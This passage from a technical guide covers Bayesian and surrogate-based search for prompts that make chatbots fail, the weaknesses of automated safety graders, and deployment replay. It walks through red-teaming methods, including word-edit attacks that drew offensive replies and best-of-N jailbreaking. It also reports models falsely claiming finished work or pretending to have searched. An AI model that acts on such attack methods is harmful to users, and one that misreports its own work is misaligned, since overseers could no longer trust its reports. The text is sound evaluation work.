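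If the length-scale grows with the square root of D, the correlation between two typical points no longer depends on the number of dimensions. In the example it becomes 0.85. Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) report in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* that this change made the decades-old combination of a squared exponential kernel and expected improvement competitive on problems with more than 6,000 dimensions. Embeddings of length 1 avoid the original problem because two of them are never more than 2 apart, however many coordinates they have. For these, the tester should set the length-scale from typical distances in the pool.

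Doumont and colleagues then tried the linear kernel, which in its plain form works badly on a cube. Its prediction and uncertainty both rise towards the edge, so expected improvement always picks a point on the boundary. They solved this by mapping the cube onto a sphere, where no point is further out than any other. With 1,000 evaluations, the modified kernel matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to 6,392 dimensions, including car design and robot control. It also beat an approximate Gaussian process at designing molecules in a 256-dimensional space, with 20,000 evaluations. The molecule experiments are the closest to prompts, since a neural network had turned each molecule into a list of numbers. Text embeddings of length 1 already lie on a sphere, so the linear kernel seems worth trying on them.

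The linear surrogate predicted scores at random points less accurately than the standard one, but did about as well at the points the search chose next. Doumont and colleagues suggest that the search stays within small areas where a linear approximation is good enough, although they regard the question as open. If they are right, a surrogate can guide a search well and still be a poor basis for claiming that no worse prompt exists elsewhere.

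Separate length-scales are also harder to justify in many dimensions. Tang, Muthyala and Paulson (2026), in *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions*, show that the scores constrain the length-scales only through the distances between pairs of tested inputs. Ten tests give 45 pairs, so with more than 45 coordinates, some combinations of length-scales fit the data equally well but make different predictions for new inputs. An embedding with 768 coordinates needs at least 40 tests to get past this limit, and even then the data may only weakly constrain many of the length-scales.

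Tang and colleagues replaced the separate length-scales with a single shared one and kept everything else the same. On random functions of 100 variables, the shared length-scale gave better median results even though the variables had different length-scales. Separate length-scales did better when these differences were extreme, with a range of up to 199 to 1. On six practical problems with 100 to 6,392 dimensions, the shared length-scale was clearly better on two, and the evidence was weaker or mixed on the others.

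Another approach is to search a small box, known as a trust region, around the best input so far. The search enlarges the box after a run of improvements, shrinks it after a run of failures, and restarts elsewhere when the box becomes very small. Namura and Takemori choose the new starting place by averaging expected improvement over a whole box, so that the choice doesn't depend on one narrow peak. The equivalent for prompts would be to test rewrites of the worst prompt found so far, and move to a different kind of request when the rewrites stop producing higher scores.

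None of the main experiments in these papers used prompts. They also compare methods by how good a result each one reaches, which may fall short of the true maximum. Doumont and colleagues consider finding the maximum "all but impossible" when there are only about as many evaluations as dimensions. A tester who can run 1,000 tests over 768 coordinates is in that position, although a finite pool of real prompts should be easier to search than a whole cube.

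### Bayesian red teaming

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee et al., 2023) describes a search for prompts that made chatbots respond offensively. The main target was BlenderBot-3B, an open dialogue model far weaker than today's chatbots, so the failure rates are now mainly of historical interest, but the design of the search is still useful.

The grader is a classifier that gives each exchange a score from −1 to 1, and any score above 0 counts as a failure. BlenderBot always chose its most probable next word, so the same prompt always got the same response and the search did not have to handle noise. The simpler version of the method searches a fixed prompt pool:

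1. Test 50 prompts chosen at random.
2. Select up to 1,000 tested prompts that are as different from each other as possible, and fit a Gaussian process to their scores. It uses 768 coordinates, each with its own length-scale.
3. Calculate the expected improvement of the untested prompts and keep the 200 with the highest values.
4. Choose ten of these as a batch. The first is the prompt with the highest expected improvement. Each of the others is the one that most increases the determinant of the batch's posterior covariance matrix. The determinant is small when two predictions are strongly correlated, so this step avoids near-copies.
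5. Test the batch and return to the second step.

A budget of 20,000 queries allows about 2,000 batches. The whole run took three hours on a single graphics processor for one of the smaller pools.

Lee and colleagues wanted varied failures, so they subtract a penalty from the score:

L(x) = f(x) − λg(x).

Here g(x) measures how many words and word pairs the prompt shares with the failures found so far, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The search can calculate g(x) exactly, so the penalty lowers the prediction for a repetitive prompt without changing its uncertainty. The program raises λ by 1% whenever the failures become too alike and lowers it when they are varied enough. Two paraphrases with no words in common count as completely different, so the method measures variety in wording more than variety in failures.

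The method also changes the reference value in expected improvement. The usual reference is the best result so far, but Lee and colleagues use

L⁺ = max [min(f(t), 0) − λg(t)], over all tested prompts t.

(The paper's pseudocode has a plus sign before λ, which contradicts this definition and is probably a misprint.) The term min(f(t), 0) caps every score at the failure threshold. If we ignore the penalty, the reference reaches 0 with the first failure and never rises again. Even after the search has found a response that scores 0.9, a new prompt that is almost certain to score 0.5 still ranks very highly. The method ranks prompts with higher predicted scores higher, but gives no special credit for beating 0.9. This suits researchers who want many failures, but a worst-case search needs a reference that rises with the worst failure found.

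### Searching beyond the pool with word edits

The second version of the method can replace up to three words in each prompt. A language model proposes up to 40 replacements for each word, all the same part of speech as the original. A prompt of only 20 words can then have about 73 million versions with three replacements, too many to rank even with a surrogate that takes little compute.

Lee and colleagues therefore use two surrogates. The selector predicts the highest score that any edited version of a pool prompt could reach, and the search uses it to choose which prompts to edit. The editor predicts the score of a particular edited version. It picks three replacements one at a time, each the best given those already chosen, which requires at most about 2,400 predictions. The selector is trained only on edits that the search has tested, so it can underestimate the highest score for a prompt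 whose most dangerous edit is untested.

Some edits are small and natural. When the editor changed "bring" to "grab" in a question about what to take to a desert island, BlenderBot's answer changed from food and water to a gun. Other edits would probably fail a realism check. In a question about having a chance to turn back time, the editor replaced "chance" with "superpower" and "time" with "today", which the three-word limit allows.

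Lee and colleagues also tested a penalty for unusual wording, based on how poorly GPT-2, a small language model, predicts the prompt. In a search without edits, the penalty lowered the prompts' average perplexity (a measure of how surprising the text is) from 133 to 94 without reducing the number or variety of failures found. This is encouraging for adding a realism requirement, but the penalty has the weaknesses of a likelihood rule, and the search can still choose a very strange prompt if its predicted score is high enough.

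### What the searches found

The table gives the share of 20,000 queries that made BlenderBot fail. The third column shows the results of a simple alternative, which runs the classifier on the prompts alone and sends the most offensive ones to BlenderBot.

| Prompt pool | Random choice | Most offensive prompts | Search of the pool | Search with word edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written by the model Bloom (1 million) | 0.8% | 7.8% | 10.3% | 39.1% |
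| Questions written by the model OPT-66B (500,000) | 4.2% | 41.5% | 11.4% | 70.8% |
| ConvAI2 dialogues (116,000) | 1.1% | 4.8% | 4.3% | 44.0% |
| Empathetic Dialogues (63,000) | 2.8% | 6.5% | 7.0% | 41.3% |
| Bot Adversarial Dialogue (63,000) | 25.2% | 57.2% | 50.2% | 65.2% |

On the Bloom pool, the search found about 2,060 failures, and random selection found about 160. The improvement on ConvAI2 looks much smaller because that pool contains few failures. If 1.1% of its 116,000 prompts cause one, the pool contains about 1,300 failures, so even a perfect search could not have exceeded a failure rate of 6.4%. The search found about two thirds of those failures.

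Sending the most offensive prompts did better than the plain search on three of the five pools, and nearly four times as well on the OPT-66B pool. This method needs a classifier score for every prompt in the pool, but these scores take far less computation than responses from a large target model, so Lee and colleagues also tried adding the prompt's offensiveness to the surrogate's coordinates. On all five pools, the search then did at least as well as sending the most offensive prompts, though on three of them the gain was less than one percentage point.

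Most testers care more about an offensive reply to an innocent prompt than about one to an offensive prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore also ran the search after removing every prompt that the classifier considered offensive. In the remaining Bloom pool, randomly chosen prompts caused failures 0.6% of the time. The search reached 6.4% without edits and 15.6% with them, using the offensiveness score as an extra coordinate in both cases. On ConvAI2, the corresponding rates were 0.8%, 3.4% and 21.2%. Sending the remaining ConvAI2 prompts in order of offensiveness also reached 3.4%, so the surrogate improved on that ordering only when it could edit prompts.

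Two other methods generate new prompts with a language model. One shows the model examples from the pool, favouring those that caused the worst responses, and the other fine-tunes it on prompts that caused failures. Both first need the target model's response to every prompt in the pool, so on the Bloom pool they used 1,020,000 queries, while the Bayesian search used 20,000. The better of the two still reached only 12.0% on that pool, compared with 39.1% for the search with edits.

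The method also worked on larger models. With 5,000 queries to a friendly chatbot based on GPT-3.5, random choice caused failures 10.7% of the time, the plain search 40.4% and the search with edits 64.2%. Against a deliberately sarcastic chatbot, the search with edits reached 82.8%, less than the 85.4% from sending the most offensive prompts.

A high failure rate could partly reflect errors by the classifier. Lee and colleagues had three people judge each of 500 test cases from the ConvAI2 search with edits. The classifier had flagged 224 of these as failures, and most of the judges agreed on 131 (58%) but not on the other 93. Agreement was lower for the two generation methods, at 38% and 28%, so the search does not seem to have exploited the classifier's mistakes more than they did.

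Language models wrote two of the pools, and the dialogue pools came from datasets collected for research, so most of the pools were not logs of real use. The experiments therefore show that a surrogate can find failures efficiently in a large collection of prompts, but not how often it would find a failing prompt that a chatbot's users might send.

### ProEval: starting from what earlier models got wrong

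Lee and colleagues' search starts with no information about the target model. Developers usually have results from earlier models, though, and prompts that made those models fail are sensible places to start. Huang and colleagues at Google DeepMind built ProEval around this idea. It scores a failure as 1 and a pass as 0.

When earlier models have answered exactly the same questions, ProEval takes its prior directly from their results. The prior mean for a question is the share of earlier models that failed it. The prior covariance between two questions is the sample covariance of their scores:

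k(x, x′) = (1/(N − 1)) Σᵢ (yᵢ(x) − ȳ(x)) (yᵢ(x′) − ȳ(x′)),

where N is the number of earlier models, yᵢ(x) is model i's score on question x, and ȳ(x) is the average score on that question.

Suppose that four models have answered questions A and B. Two failed A, and both of these also failed B. Of the two that passed A, one failed B. The prior means are then 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, the variance for A is 0.333, and the covariance is 0.167. If a new model fails A, and we ignore noise, its predicted score on B rises to

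0.75 + (0.167/0.333) × (1 − 0.5) = 1.

If the model passes A, the prediction for B falls to 0.5. This can happen even if the questions have no words in common, because this kernel depends only on which models failed them.

This calculation can miss weaknesses that no earlier model had, which is a problem for a worst-case search. If every earlier model passed a question, the question's prior mean and variance are both zero, so the surrogate treats the new model's success as certain, whatever the results on other questions. But a new model may well have a new weakness, for example if a change in its training made it too eager to agree with users. A tester using this kernel should therefore add some variance to every question, or set aside part of the budget for prompts that all earlier models handled well.

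For questions with no history, ProEval uses text embeddings with a Matérn kernel. It can also train a small network to adjust the embeddings, moving questions closer together if the same earlier models tended to fail on them. Huang and colleagues used these embedding methods in their failure-finding experiments.

Earlier results from other models can also mislead. In tests of how well ProEval estimates a model's average error rate, Huang and colleagues found that the worst choice of two source models gave errors up to 100 times as large as the best. When Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were used to estimate each other's error rates, the estimates were off by less than 0.01. Results from the smaller Gemma 3 12B gave errors above 0.10, and those from Gemini 3 Pro gave errors above 0.07, so models from the same developer don't necessarily fail alike. ProEval therefore groups models by their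 results on other benchmarks and uses only those in the target model's group. It gives no estimate if the group has fewer than three models.

### How ProEval looks for failures

ProEval tries to map the failure region, which contains every input whose score is at least some threshold λ. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty weight above.) Its acquisition function is

α(x) = s²(x) if m(x) + βs(x) ≥ λ, and 0 otherwise.

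With β = 0, the rule picks the input with the most uncertain prediction among those that are at least 50% likely to be failures. Testing a failure that the surrogate already predicts with confidence adds little information, so the search moves on to parts of the region where the surrogate's predictions are less certain.

ProEval can also write new questions. It takes the pool questions that rank highest under this rule and prompts a language model to identify what they have in common and write a harder one. The new questions tend to resemble the originals, so a further version also assigns a topic. It chooses topics by balancing those that have produced many failures against those it has rarely tried, then prompts the language model to carry the difficulty over to the new topic.

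Huang and colleagues tested these methods on reasoning questions from StrategyQA and GSM8K. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions with unstated reasoning steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the new questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was the target model. Each run had 100 tests. The table shows the share of questions that the target model failed when the surrogate used unadjusted embeddings.

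| Method | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the pool | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Surrogate's choice from the pool | 48.0% | 30.0% |
| New questions, no guidance | 30.3% | 7.3% |
| New questions, based on random examples | 22.3% | 6.3% |
| New questions, based on likely failures | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| New questions, based on likely failures with an assigned topic | 26.0% | 31.3% |

With the same instructions, using likely failures instead of random examples nearly doubled the failure rate on StrategyQA and more than quadrupled it on GSM8K. Adjusting the embeddings to earlier models' results did not help much. It slightly lowered the failure rates for choosing from the pool, to 46.0% and 28.0%. For new questions, it raised the rate only for the version with assigned topics on StrategyQA, to 33.0%.

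On StrategyQA, Gemini 3 Pro did surprisingly well without guidance. It reached 30.3%, compared with 26.0% for likely failures with an assigned topic and 33.0% for both kinds of guided generation with adjusted embeddings. Chance could easily account for the 2.7-point gap with the latter. However, the unguided questions were much more alike, so these failures probably covered fewer distinct weaknesses.

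The 30.3% is also unusually high compared with the other unguided results. The same method made the weaker Gemma 3 27B fail 20.5% of the time, and when GPT-5 wrote the questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 15.1%. Guidance consistently raised the failure rates of the other target models. GPT-5 failed 5.1% of unguided StrategyQA questions and between 15.4% and 18.9% of guided ones. On GSM8K, it failed 3.2% without guidance and between 15.3% and 20.5% with it.

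### Checking the questions that a language model writes

The new questions have no official answers, so Huang and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro's. If one of those is wrong, they may count a correct response as a failure. To check, four of the researchers solved 80 of the new questions themselves and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 72 correctly.

On five of the other eight, the target model gave the same wrong answer as Gemini 3 Pro, so the experiment would have missed a failure. On two, it gave a different wrong answer, which would correctly count as a failure. On the last, it gave the right answer for bad reasons. Huang and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are lower bounds. The sample supports this on balance, with five missed failures and only one questionable one, but it is small, and it is clearly possible for the experiment to count false failures too.

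This check covers only whether the answers are correct. The experiment did not test whether anyone would ask the questions, and a language model told to write a harder question may well write a contrived one. For a worst-case search, the tester would have to remove new prompts that fall outside an estimated input region before testing the rest.

Huang and colleagues used safety datasets only to estimate average performance. In those experiments, the target model judged whether content was safe, and its score depended on whether people agreed. The search for failures used only reasoning questions. Harmful responses may be harder to predict from earlier models, because developers often train new models to avoid the harmful responses they know about.

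### The worst prompt or the whole failure region

Huang and colleagues describe Bayesian red teaming as an optimisation method, whereas they try to map the whole failure region. The capped reference value makes the two methods more similar than this contrast suggests, because failures milder than the worst one found still count in both. The methods do differ from each other, and neither is an ordinary search for the maximum.

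Suppose the failure threshold is 0, the worst score so far is 0.9, and three prompts remain untested. We ignore the penalty for repetition and set β = 0.

| Prompt | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Expected improvement over 0.9 | Expected improvement over 0 | ProEval's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 0.10 | less than 0.00001 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
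| R | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.040 | 0.27 | 0 |

Each rule chooses a different prompt. Bayesian red teaming picks P, which is almost certain to be another failure. ProEval picks Q, which is probably a failure but could turn out to be mild or severe. A search for the maximum picks R, which is more likely than not to be harmless. R is slightly less likely than Q to exceed 0.9, but if it did, it would do so by a larger margin on average.

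Whether to search for many failures or the single worst one depends on what the tester will do with the results. A developer who wants to repair a model needs many different failures and would learn little from the worst one alone. But a failure count is a poor guide to the worst case, because a hundred rude replies raise it more than one reply that leads to a fatal overdose.

The published results report only how many failures the searches found and how varied they were. In ProEval's experiments every failure scores exactly 1, so they all tie for the maximum. Lee and colleagues use a graded score, but it is a classifier's rating of offensiveness, and they do not report the highest scores reached. We therefore have good evidence that a surrogate helps to find failures in language models, but very little evidence about whether it finds the most severe ones.

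A tester could adapt ProEval's rule to look for severe failures by gradually raising the threshold λ. With harm scores from 0 to 10, the search might start at λ = 4. Once it has found 20 prompts that score above 4, the tester would raise λ to the median of their scores and continue. Each increase would concentrate the search on a smaller and more dangerous part of the region, while the early rounds would still give the developer a range of milder failures to repair. The method needs a grader that can reliably tell a 9 from a 6, which is harder than telling failures from passes.

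## Checking the grader before believing the maximum

A search for the highest score returns the prompt that the grader rates worst, which may not be the prompt that does the most harm. We can split the score from one test of prompt x into three parts:

y = h(x) + b(x) + ε

Here h(x) is the true average harm of the responses to x, b(x) is the grader's systematic error on those responses, and ε is random error. Repeating the test averages out ε but leaves h(x) + b(x), which is the f(x) of earlier sections. For example, if a grader always scores a warning about overdoses as advice to take one, repeating the test a thousand times won't correct the score.

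### The best of many noisy scores is too high

Suppose that all the prompts in a pool are equally harmful, that the grader has no systematic error, and that the tester scores each prompt once. Random error exceeds 2.33 standard deviations about once in 100 draws. In a pool of 100, we should therefore expect about one prompt to score that far above the truth, and the tester will pick it as the worst. For the exact figure, note that the highest of N draws is below u only if all N are, which has probability Φ(u)^N. The expected excess is then

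τ ∫ u · N φ(u) Φ(u)^(N−1) du, over all u,

where τ is again the standard deviation of the noise. This comes to about 2.5τ for 100 prompts, 3.2τ for the 1,000 in the earlier example and 3.9τ for 10,000. Averaging 25 responses per prompt cuts the excess to a fifth.

The bias is smaller when the prompts' true scores differ, because part of the winner's lead then comes from real harm. If the true scores are normally distributed and vary as much as the noise does, about half of the winner's lead over the average prompt is noise. With 100 prompts, the winner's measured score is then about 1.8τ higher than its true score.

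Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the same bias in public rankings of language models. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 systems tied for first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that selection inflated this score by 0.9 percentage points, which is more than the median of 0.8 points by which new leaders raised the record in 2025. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. A prompt search will often have a larger bias, because it compares thousands of candidates and may test each one only a few times.

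The remedy is to retest the finalists, as described earlier. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also recommends freezing the shortlist when a search ends and scoring it on new data. But choosing a winner from the new scores brings back some of the bias. If five finalists each have a true failure rate of 50% and the tester draws 50 new responses to each, the highest measured rate will average about 58%. The tester can avoid this by reporting all five rates, or by using half of the new responses to choose the winner and the other half to estimate its rate.

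### Why a search finds the grader's blind spots

The surrogate smooths out the grader's random errors, which are unrelated from one similar prompt to the next, but it learns systematic errors just as it learns real harm, because similar prompts tend to share them.

Suppose a parent asks how to recognise an overdose, and the chatbot correctly lists the symptoms and the dangerous dose. The grader wrongly gives the response 0.9 because it mentions that dose. The surrogate then predicts high scores for similar questions, so the search tests more of them, and each gets the same wrong score. A random sample would contain these questions only as often as users ask them.

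Scores that are too low also misdirect the search. If the grader gives a dangerous answer a low score because it opens with an apology, the surrogate predicts low scores for similar prompts and the search moves away from them.

False flags can outnumber real failures even without a search. Suppose 0.1% of prompts cause harm, and the grader catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 cause harm and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Of the roughly 590 flagged prompts, 90, or about 15%, are real failures.

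A search can raise the rate of real failures, the rate of false flags, or both:

| Prompts tested | Truly harmful | Share of harmless ones flagged | Share of all prompts flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random traffic | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15% |
| Search that finds more real failures | 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 90% |
| Search that also finds blind spots | 5% | 20% | 24% | 19% |
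| Search that finds mostly blind spots | 1% | 20% | 21% | 4% |

The first two searches find equally many real failures, but the one that also finds blind spots flags nearly five times as many prompts, so a tester who looked only at the number of flags would prefer it.

The assumed 0.5% may be too low. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four safety graders on 100 human-labelled responses and found that they wrongly flagged between 10% and 22% of the harmless ones. The responses came from a benchmark of attacks on language models, so they were probably harder to grade than ordinary traffic. But if a grader flagged 10% of harmless responses in random traffic, fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be correct.

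*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides direct evidence of false flags in searches. The researchers used five attack methods to put 100 harmful requests to four open models. People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that one grader had flagged, and judged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. Only about 22% of the flags were therefore real. (The paper prints the two percentages the wrong way round, but its description of the ratings fits these counts.)

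One of the attacks, best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and keeps the response that the grader rates most harmful. In the paper's leading example, it had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false flags and the lowest afterwards. Best-of-N has no surrogate, but like a Bayesian search it selects for high grader scores.

In Lee and colleagues' ConvAI2 search with word edits, people confirmed 58% of the flags they checked, so the same correction lowers the failure rate from 44% to about 26%. That rate is still high, but the correction is too large to leave out.

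### How far graders agree with people

Some studies report good agreement between graders and people, often measured by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared a grader with native speakers and found kappas of 0.81 to 0.84 for safe-or-unsafe verdicts in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), one person labelled 185 responses without seeing the grader's verdicts, and kappa was 0.86.

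High overall agreement between graders can hide a lot of disagreement about the flagged cases, which are the ones a worst-case search reports. In the same paper, a second grader from another company scored 250 responses and agreed with the first on 95.2% of them. One grader flagged 21 responses and the other 19, so at that rate of agreement they had only 14 flags in common. Each grader therefore did not flag a quarter to a third of the responses that the other flagged.

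The graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had a harder test, because another grader had already flagged every response. On a balanced set of 2,746 responses, the four graders were on average only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Changing the cut-off did not help. For responses from one target model, the chance that a grader called JailJudge ranked a harmful response above a harmless one was between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. These figures probably have little bearing on ordinary traffic, but they are highly relevant to a list of top-scoring prompts.

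How much graders agree also depends on the type of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) had six graders judge responses to 356 prompts. For violence and similar harms, the graders' agreement on whether a response was safe was 0.60 on a kappa-like scale. For automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance, it was −0.04, slightly worse than chance, although the raw agreement was 74%. One grader rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. The study had no human labels, so it doesn't show which grader was right. But a question about a child's medicine seems closer to regulated advice than to violence, so a tester should not rely on a grader's good record with violent content for such questions.

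A response's style can change a grader's verdict even when the content stays the same. Eiras and colleagues rewrote their 100 responses as stories, and a person gave every rewritten response the same label as before. One grader then missed 36% of the harmful responses, up from 12%, and another missed 70%, up from 50%. A third missed no more harmful responses than before but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. There were only 50 harmful responses, so a change of a few percentage points means little, but the larger changes are hard to dismiss.

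Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 graders which of two responses was safer for 2,303 pairs, each labelled by three people. The graders agreed with the human majority 62% to 71% of the time. Most graders preferred a response that began with an apology to an otherwise identical copy, and one did so almost every time. Length mattered much less. Padding one model's responses without changing their meaning moved its win rate by less than 2.5 percentage points. The graders compared pairs, so the effect on a single harm score could differ.

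Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also ran the graders twice on the same pairs. At most 5.7% of verdicts changed, far less than the 29% to 38% on which the graders disagreed with people. So running the same grader repeatedly would not remove most of the disagreement.

More detailed instructions may not help much either. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave 13 graders altered definitions of safety. On one multilingual set, the new definitions should have changed more than 15% of verdicts, but the graders changed only about 5%. They changed more than twice as many when told to sort the same texts into "1" and "2", with no mention of safety. This suggests asking a grader of medical advice a narrow factual question, such as whether the response recommends more than a stated dose, rather than whether the response is safe.

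### Confirming what the search found

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to weigh a reproduced failure as evidence. If a procedure has probability ε of reporting a failure when the model is incapable of producing one, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of it by 1/ε. For a single test with a false-flag rate of 0.5%, that factor is 200. But a search that runs 3,000 such tests will almost certainly produce at least one false flag, so ε for the whole search is close to 1 and a flag is almost no evidence. A separate confirmation step that wrongly confirms a failure only 1% of the time raises the factor to about 100.

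To confirm the result, the tester first collects fresh responses to every finalist. The tester should keep the results for finalists that no longer fail, because dropping them would be another form of selection.

A second grader, whose scores the search never used, should then score the fresh responses. This check is much more useful if the two graders' errors are independent. In the random-traffic example, a second grader with independent errors would confirm 81 of the 90 real failures and only two or three of the 500 false flags, so about 97% of the confirmed flags would be real. If it instead repeated 60% of the first grader's false flags, only 21% of the confirmed flags would be real.

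Graders often make the same errors. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, graders that were right 51% to 59% of the time overall were right only 17% to 30% of the time on responses that all the other graders got wrong. For some kinds of request, the graders were almost unanimous and still usually wrong. A second grader from another developer is therefore a useful filter, but it can't replace people.

Reviewers should see every finalist and a random share of the flagged and unflagged responses from the whole search, shuffled together and without the grader's scores. They also need the right expertise and instructions. The labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* judged whether the model had complied with a harmful request, even if the instructions it gave would not have worked. But for a child's medicine, the tester needs a pharmacist or doctor to judge whether the dose is dangerous, and how dangerous.

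For example, suppose a search tests 3,000 prompts, with one response each, and the grader flags 400. Reviewers look at 100 of the flagged responses and 200 of the others, and find 60 and 4 harmful ones respectively. The estimates are then:

| Quantity | Calculation | Share of the 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw failure rate | 400 flagged | 13.3% |
| Confirmed failure rate | 400 × 0.60 = 240 | 8.0% |
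| Missed failures | 2,600 × 0.02 = 52 | 1.7% |

The last figure is very uncertain, because with only four cases the number of missed failures could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 131. But these four responses may be the most useful result of the review, because they show which real failures the grader scores too low. Those low scores will have steered the search away from similar prompts. The tester can correct the grader, rescore the earlier responses, refit the surrogate and continue the search. It makes sense to hold a first review after a few hundred tests, before the search has used most of its budget on the grader's mistakes.

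It is tempting to save reviewers' time by using error rates measured elsewhere. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the standard correction:

true rate = (raw rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of harmless responses that it passes. In the random-traffic example, the raw rate is 0.59%, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 99.5%, and the formula returns the true rate of 0.1%. If the tester had estimated the specificity as 99.4%, the result would have been slightly below zero.

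The formula also assumes that the grader is equally accurate on the new responses, which is unlikely because a search tends to find the grader's mistakes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a grader's accuracy can differ greatly between two models answering the same biology questions. The formula's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one, was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the grader's error rates on one model's answers could make the better model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The tester should therefore measure the grader's errors on responses from the search itself.

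The confirmed rate should appear beside the raw one, with each labelled to show what it counts. Kaur describes a report on the model Claude 2 in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a harmful response. The developers had drawn five responses to each prompt, so the report gives a failure rate per prompt, but readers can't calculate from it how often a single response was harmful.

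## Other ways to find failures on realistic prompts

A tester with a log can also find failures without a surrogate. The simplest way is to run the new model on logged conversations and count its failures, which at least one large developer has started doing before releasing a model. Other methods estimate the rates of failures too rare to count this way, or use a language model to write new test prompts. These methods differ from Bayesian search in what keeps their prompts realistic, how many tests they need, and whether they return a rate or a set of failing prompts.

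### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's version of this is called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and drop the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
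3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of replies it flags as the forecast of that failure's prevalence.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The prompts are realistic because users sent them, and the last step shows how accurate the forecasts were. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the results mainly describe ordinary chat. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about finished work.

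They first checked whether replay could predict which failures would become more common, comparing it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For types of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the six errors made with the challenging prompts concerned extremism, where no model failed on any of the prompts, so they could not show a change. When smaller changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16, a much narrower gap.

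Replay did less well against a cruder method, which assumes that GPT-5.2's rates will continue. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than this method, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66). Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It was closer for 8 of the 11 whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. When a rate hardly changes, the old rate is a very accurate forecast, and any bias in the replay puts it at a disadvantage.

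Individual forecasts ranged from excellent to very poor. False statements about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000 replies, and replay had forecast 198. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts for the GPT-5 series.

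To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 answer prompts from its own period of use and compared the result with its real rates. The model and the period were the same, so any difference had to come from the replay environment. They also compared GPT-5.4's replies to these prompts with its replies to prompts from GPT-5.2's period, which isolates the effect of using old prompts. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The environment's errors probably arose mainly because the replay generated replies with a different system from the real product, a mismatch OpenAI has since corrected. A Bayesian search can have the same problem if it sends prompts through a developer interface while users reach the model through an app with its own tools and instructions.

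Rates of misbehaviour also drifted while a model was in use. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during these weeks, so changes in what users asked may not fully explain the drift. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

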